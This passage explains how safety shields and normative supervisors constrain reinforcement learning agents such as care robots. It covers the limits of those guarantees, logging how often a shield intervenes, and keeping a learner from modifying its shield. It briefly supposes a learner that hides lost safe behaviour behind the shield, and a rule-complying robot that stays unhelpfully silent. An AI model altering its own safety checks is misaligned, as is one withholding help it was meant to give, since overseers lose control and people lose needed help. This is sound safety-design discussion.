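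The calculation relies on a model of how the robot moves. If the floor is wet and the robot needs longer to stop, it may hit the bed even though the shield worked as designed. Anisimov and colleagues use labels for individual actions instead of a full model, but these labels only cover dangers one step ahead. They suggest deriving labels from a shield in future, to cover dangers several steps ahead.

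Ethical rules often have exceptions, which a list of forbidden states handles badly. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Emery Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor that uses a theorem prover for a logic of obligations in which one rule can override another. At each step, the supervisor works out which of the learner's possible actions comply with the rules. If none does, it picks an action that violates them as little as possible. A care robot's supervisor could forbid sharing information with the doctor against a patient's wishes unless the patient's life is in danger.

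This would guarantee that the robot complies with the written rules whenever a compliant action exists and the supervisor's description of the situation is correct. If another component fails to detect that the patient's life is in danger, the supervisor will block the call that the exception was meant to allow. So the grounding problem remains, although the proof no longer depends on how the learner represents ethics.

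Forbidding bad actions also does not make a robot helpful. If silence always complies with the rules, a robot that never tells anyone anything passes every check. Designers can add an obligation to call for help in an emergency, but they must foresee the emergencies and describe them in terms the supervisor can test.

Anisimov and colleagues add that a shield may hide that a learner has forgotten how to behave safely. The robot's behaviour looks the same, but it now depends entirely on the shield. Engineers could detect this by recording how often the shield intervenes. If it blocked 1% of proposed actions before an update and 40% afterwards, they would have good reason to undo the update.

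The learner must also be unable to alter the shield. Russell and colleagues point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system reasons correctly. A machine that rewrites its own program therefore could not simply certify an equally capable successor. Engineers can avoid this difficulty with a small shield that the machine cannot modify, because they can verify the shield from outside.
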